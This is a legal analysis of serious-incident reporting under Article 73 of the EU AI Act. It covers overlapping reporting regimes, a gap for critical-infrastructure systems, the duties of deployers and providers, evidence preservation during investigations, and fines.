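Software can also make it hard to tell where an incident occurred. An employer in Ireland may use a tool running on servers in Sweden to reject an applicant living in Portugal. The Act does not specify which of these places counts. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that does not know the exact location uses the deployer's place of business, which here would be Ireland. This is practical because a provider normally knows who its customers are. However, it does not help a provider that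 knows all the facts but still cannot tell whether the incident "occurred" where the employer made the decision or where the applicant was harmed by it.

### Reports limited to fundamental rights

Two paragraphs of Article 73 narrow the duty for providers that already report incidents under other EU laws. Under the AI Act, these providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, which fall under point (c) of the definition, and not deaths, injuries, infrastructure disruptions or damage to property and the environment.

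Article 73(10) covers medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the medical device rules. If the software works worse for patients of a particular ethnic background, in breach of equality law, the manufacturer reports that under Article 73, to an authority the Member State chose for this purpose.

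Article 73(9) covers Annex III systems whose providers are subject to EU laws with "equivalent" reporting obligations. The Act does not name those laws, but the European Commission's draft points to three: NIS2 on cybersecurity, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms.

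The deadlines in these laws are quite different from those in Article 73:

| Law | Who reports | First report | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Immediately, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete report, no fixed date |
| MDR | Device manufacturers | Immediately, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete report |
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours of awareness, final report a month after the notification |
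| CER | Critical entities | 24 hours | Detailed report within a month, where relevant |
| DORA | Financial entities | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| GDPR | Controllers of personal data | 72 hours, where feasible | Further information in phases |

Except for the MDR, these laws require a first report sooner than the AI Act does. NIS2, CER and DORA also set a deadline for the final report, whereas Article 73 does not.

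One fault can trigger several of these deadlines. Suppose a bank develops its own credit-scoring system, and a faulty update exposes applicants' data and causes the system to reject people from certain neighbourhoods. The bank might have to report to its financial supervisor under DORA within a day and to the data protection authority under the GDPR within three days. It might also have up to 15 days to report the discrimination under Article 73, usually to the same financial supervisor.

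In the draft, the Commission promises to explain later how Article 73 fits with the GDPR, with product laws such as those on lifts and toys, and with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products. Manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents under that Act since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

### The gap for critical infrastructure

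The draft's treatment of Article 73(9) creates a problem for the two-day limit. Annex III, point 2, lists AI safety components used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission reasons that, because these sectors are subject to CER and NIS2, incidents with these systems are reportable only if they violate fundamental rights.

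Yet these systems are the most likely to disrupt critical infrastructure. If the draft is right, the two-day limit for infrastructure, the strictest in Article 73, would exempt nearly every system that could cause such a disruption. It would apply only to unusual cases, such as a staff-scheduling system that leaves a power station without operators.

The Act's wording does not require this result. Article 73(9) exempts systems whose "providers" are subject to equivalent reporting duties, but the draft's paraphrase leaves out the providers and refers to systems that are subject to such duties. The difference matters because the company that runs a power grid is often not the company that wrote its software. The grid operator reports under NIS2, but a small software firm that sells it a load-balancing tool may have no duties under NIS2. In that case, the Act requires the firm to report an irreversible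 disruption within two days, while the draft would not require it to report the disruption at all.

Article 73(10) supports the stricter reading. It exempts medical devices as a category, whoever makes them. The legislators could have done the same for infrastructure systems but chose a test based on the provider.

The draft is also inconsistent. Under its definitions section, when an AI fault causes an irreversible disruption and a customer reports it under NIS2, the disruption is also a serious incident for the provider. That passage would have almost no purpose if the provider were exempt from reporting such incidents.

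The other laws may also not be equivalent, even for a provider that is subject to them. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services provided through network and information systems. Suppose an AI safety component in a gas network misreads the pressure and an explosion kills a worker, while data and services remain intact. This might not be an incident under NIS2, but the draft would still remove it from Article 73. AFME and other industry groups have good reason to object to reporting the same event twice, but in this case the authorities might not receive a report under either law.

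The draft makes the same mistake in its section on finance, where the test is whether AI systems "are considered financial entities". A system's provider can be a financial entity, but the system itself cannot. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool could rely on the exemption, but a software firm that sells one to banks usually could not, because it is usually outside DORA's reporting duty. The mistake has less practical effect here because credit scoring mainly threatens fundamental rights, and infringements of those rights remain reportable in any case.

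Until the Commission corrects the guidance, a provider of infrastructure software that is not itself subject to NIS2 or CER should assume that the two-day limit applies to it.

### A single entry point?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single online platform for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The proposal is part of a separate Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which is still under negotiation. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many", meaning that a company would file once and the platform would pass the information to each authority entitled to it.

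The Digital Omnibus proposal on incident reporting does not cover Article 73 reports. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws affected as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER, the Cyber Resilience Act and eIDAS (the EU's rules on electronic identity). Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that AI incident reporting is "not yet included". In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add it.

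A shared platform would save a provider some duplicate paperwork, but it would not by itself align the deadlines. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal keeps NIS2's existing triggers and time limits. The platform is also an awkward fit for some AI incidents, because ENISA deals with cybersecurity and a recruitment tool that discriminates against women may have no security fault.

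The platform may be dropped during negotiations. Several Member States reject it as complex and a possible risk to national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a compromise text from Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, would have each country set up its own entry point instead. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and must now settle the final text with Parliament. Providers should therefore plan to send Article 73 reports separately to the authority in each country where an incident occurred.

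## What must providers and deployers do after an incident?

The deployer of an AI system will often learn of an incident before the provider does, because deployers such as hospitals and employers deal directly with the injured patient or rejected applicant. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to tell the provider what they know, so that the provider can report and investigate under Article 73.

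### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Because the authorities should hear from the deployer as well as the provider, a provider cannot easily conceal an incident.

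Even if nobody has been hurt, a deployer must also stop using a system if it has reason to think that the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights when staff follow the instructions. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the authority. This duty partly covers the near misses that Article 73 leaves out. For example, if a physician catches a tumour that the scan-reading tool overlooked, the hospital may still have to suspend the tool and tell the authority.

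If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The draft treats a provider as unreachable once it has not answered for 24 hours, and allows for further criteria. A deployer that uses all the time the draft allows could struggle to meet the two-day limit. If an employer discovers a widespread infringement at 9:00 on Monday, writes to the vendor at 9:00 on Tuesday and has no answer by 9:00 on Wednesday, it has until midnight that day to file the report itself.

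The employer can report the incident, assess the risk, suspend the tool and save its own records. It usually cannot examine the training data or repair the model, so its investigation will be limited until the provider can be reached. Article 26(5) does not release the provider from its own duties in the meantime.

Law enforcement authorities must report serious incidents, but they do not have to hand over sensitive operational data, meaning data about criminal investigations whose disclosure could jeopardise proceedings. For example, a police force that detains the wrong person because of a false face match must tell the vendor that the system failed, but it can withhold details of the case. The vendor may then struggle to find out why the match went wrong.

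Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, may set a different period. Discrimination can take more than six months to come to light, so the minimum may be too short. Article 26(6) does not expressly extend the period after an incident, so a deployer should switch off routine deletion as soon as it identifies an incident.

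The Omnibus postponed Article 26, so none of these duties applies before December 2027. On a minority reading, Article 73 already binds the makers of some Annex I products. If so, those makers must report incidents that their customers have no duty under the Act to tell them about.

### How the provider investigates

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must carry out the necessary investigations "without delay", including a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action (Article 73(6)). The Act sets no deadline for finishing and does not prescribe a method. In practice, the provider starts investigating before it reports, because it has to judge whether its system probably caused the incident.

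Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If a software fault makes a scan-reading tool fail in one hospital, the vendor must therefore warn the other hospitals that use it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

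The provider must cooperate with the authorities throughout. The European Commission's draft guidance would require it to communicate and react within a reasonable time, and within 24 hours at most. The Act contains no such limit. A day is enough to acknowledge a question and say when the answer will come, but often not enough to explain why a model made a particular error. The final guidance should state which of these providers must do within 24 hours.

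Under Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, authorities have full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, they need the code to assess conformity, and tests based on the other material have proved insufficient. They must keep what they obtain confidential.

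Where relevant, the provider must also cooperate with a notified body, an independent organisation that checks certain systems before they go on sale. The draft's sentence on when this is relevant is unfinished, but the obvious case is a system certified by such a body. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, so the vendor of a CV-screening tool would normally deal only with the authority.

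### The rule against altering the system

Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes", because such changes can destroy evidence.

The provider must notify the authorities before changing the system but doesn't need their permission. The Act sets no waiting period, so a provider could send an email at 10:00 and change the system at 10:05. This lets providers act quickly but protects the evidence weakly, since the system may have changed before an official reads the message. The AI Office has a stronger power over the systems it supervises. Under the European Union's amending regulation, it can order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance.

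The Act mentions only investigations that alter the system. The European Commission's draft goes further and requires notice of any change that could harm the assessment of the incident or the authority's measures. It lists three kinds of change to look for:

- changes to the components directly involved, such as software updates, new hardware or different settings
- changes that make data unavailable, such as overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools
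- changes that make it harder to reconstruct events, such as modifying log files, sensor data or the algorithms that make decisions

An update meant to fix a fault probably counts as part of the investigation, even if the provider considers it a repair, because Article 73(6) includes corrective action in the investigation (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A repair can also destroy evidence as thoroughly as a test can.

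The draft's position is weaker for training data and logs. Overwriting an old dataset does not obviously alter "the AI system", which may run exactly as before. The purpose of the rule supports the Commission's reading, but its wording does not clearly do so. Even so, a provider has little reason to overwrite data or logs without giving notice, because notice takes little effort and missing evidence would look bad in any later dispute.

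It is also unclear when the rule begins to apply. The prohibition covers "any investigation", and the safer reading is that it applies as soon as the provider knows of the incident. Article 73(6) begins "Following the reporting of a serious incident", so a provider could argue that it may change the system freely until it has reported. That would defeat the rule, since a provider may have up to 15 days before the report is due.

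### Example: a hiring tool that rejects women

A vendor discovers that its CV-screening tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, and its engineers want to retrain the model that day. If they simply replace the old model, nobody may be able to determine later whether the training data, a setting or a recent update caused the fault. But if they leave the tool running until an official examines it, more women will lose job opportunities.

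The vendor can avoid both outcomes by working in this order:

1. **Suspend use.** The vendor asks employers to stop using the tool and have staff read the applications, or switches off access itself.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** It saves an exact copy of the model version in use, with its settings, code, training data, test data and logs. It stops automatic deletion and asks employers to keep their own logs and hiring decisions.
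3. **Notify the authorities.** It sends an initial report to the authority in each country concerned, describes the planned retraining and says that it has kept the old version.
4. **Change the system.** It retrains a separate copy, tests the result and only then offers the tool to employers again.

A well-prepared provider could notify the authorities and start retraining on the same day. This is easier with software than with the physical devices for which the EU first wrote this rule, because a provider can repair one copy and leave another untouched. It should give notice even if it keeps an untouched copy, because it may not know on the first day whether that copy is complete. A perfect copy would arguably make notice unnecessary, since the change would no longer affect the evaluation.

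Switching off access could count as a change of settings under the draft. This should not delay the vendor from doing so, because switching off access is easy to reverse and leaves the model intact. The vendor can record the time and the exact change, and include both in its report.

Retraining the tool does not help the women it has already rejected. The vendor should tell employers which period and vacancies the fault affected, so that they can review those applications. Neither Article 73 nor Article 26(5) requires anyone to tell the applicants.

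If the tool had disadvantaged an ethnic group, the vendor might need data on applicants' ethnicity to detect and correct the bias. EU law treats such data as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a allows the vendor to use it under strict conditions, including that the vendor delete it once it has corrected the bias. But the data could also be evidence, so the vendor should raise the matter with the authority before deleting it. The vendor can keep aggregate test results that identify nobody.

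### Systems that change continuously

The provider can carry out the four steps only if it knows which version caused the harm and still has it. Many AI systems change every week, and some keep learning from new data while in use. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, the model used to reject her may no longer exist. Article 73 does not require providers to keep old versions. Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years, but they cannot rerun a model from its documentation alone.

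A provider can prepare for this by saving each version it releases and recording in the logs which version made each decision. If a system learns continuously, the provider would have to save copies at regular intervals and accept some uncertainty about what happened between them.

Under the draft, each update planned for the days after an incident could require notice if it touches the faulty component. Pausing all updates is the simplest way to protect the evidence but could leave a security hole open. The Act does not say whether one notice can cover a series of updates. A provider that describes the planned series in its first notice and saves a copy before each change would have a good argument that it has complied.

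A provider has the least control when its system relies on another company's model. If an update to that model introduces a bias, as in AFME's example, the recruitment provider may be unable to restore the earlier model or stop the developer from replacing the faulty one. The rule against alterations binds the provider of the high-risk system, not its supplier. But Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. That agreement is the natural place for the supplier to promise to keep old versions available and to freeze a version after an incident.

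### What the authorities do next

The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. Article 73(8) refers to Article 19 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires products that present a serious risk to be taken off the market if nothing else will remove the risk. A serious incident does not always mean that a serious risk remains. If the vendor has already suspended the hiring tool, the authority may have no reason to order anything more.

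The seven days probably run from the initial report, since Article 73(8) does not require the report to be complete. An authority may therefore have to decide with few facts. The same seven-day rule applies to the AI Office when it receives the report.

If the incident infringes fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Since the Omnibus, these bodies obtain documents under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. They can still ask a company directly if other laws give them that power. If the documents do not show whether an infringement occurred, the bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. In the hiring example, testing the retrained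 model would provide little evidence about the earlier rejections, so the equality body would need the version that the vendor preserved.

National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. This notification matters most when a fault could recur in other countries. The draft does not yet explain how warnings will reach those countries' authorities. Its entry on the Commission's role is a single line of notes that mentions an alert system.

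### Penalties

Article 99(4), which sets the maximum fines for most breaches of the Act by companies, does not list Article 73. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus added cooperation between companies in the supply chain to the list, but not incident reporting. The penalty a provider risks by not reporting to a national authority therefore depends largely on national law. Article 99(1) requires every Member State to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, but the amounts can differ from country to country.

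A national authority may be able to fine a provider for breaching a linked duty instead. Article 99(4) does name Article 16, which requires providers to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17. That system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedure could clearly be fined, but it is harder to fine one that has a sound procedure and misses a single report.

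Article 20 is often a better basis for enforcement. It requires a provider to inform the authority when it learns that its system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 16 also incorporates that duty. A company that conceals a death and leaves the faulty system running would probably breach both Article 20 and Article 73. This duty does not apply if the incident damaged only property, or if no risk remains.

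| Failure | Who can impose the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A provider does not report to a national authority | National authority or court | Set by national law |
| A provider has no reporting procedure, or does not disclose a risk under Article 20 | National authority or court | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A deployer does not pass on a serious incident under Article 26(5) | National authority or court | €15 million or 3% |
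| A provider under the AI Office's supervision does not report | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| A company gives false, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request | National authority or court, or AI Office | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two figures normally applies. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower one applies, and the Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million under the 3% rule, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could face at most €300,000.

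Article 99(4) covers breaches of Article 26, so an employer that fails to pass on an incident risks a fine under the Act itself of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Oddly, the vendor that built the tool may face a smaller fine for failing to report the same incident, if national law sets one.

The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) leaves out, under the new Article 75c(4) in the European Union's amending regulation. Two vendors could therefore sell similar recruitment tools, miss the same deadline and face different maximum fines because only one built its own underlying model.

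The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to supply information after a formal decision or ignores an order to correct its system. The provision is clumsily worded, but its natural reading caps the penalty at 5% of average daily income or turnover, or about €270,000 a day for the company with a turnover of €2 billion. The detailed procedure was still in draft in November 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the draft's rules on access to the file and on limitation periods, but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, since they may be the only source when a provider has decided not to report.

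A provider that has missed a deadline still has good reason to report. Under Article 99(7), authorities setting a fine must consider how they learned of the infringement, whether the company disclosed it, how far the company cooperated and what it did to reduce the harm.
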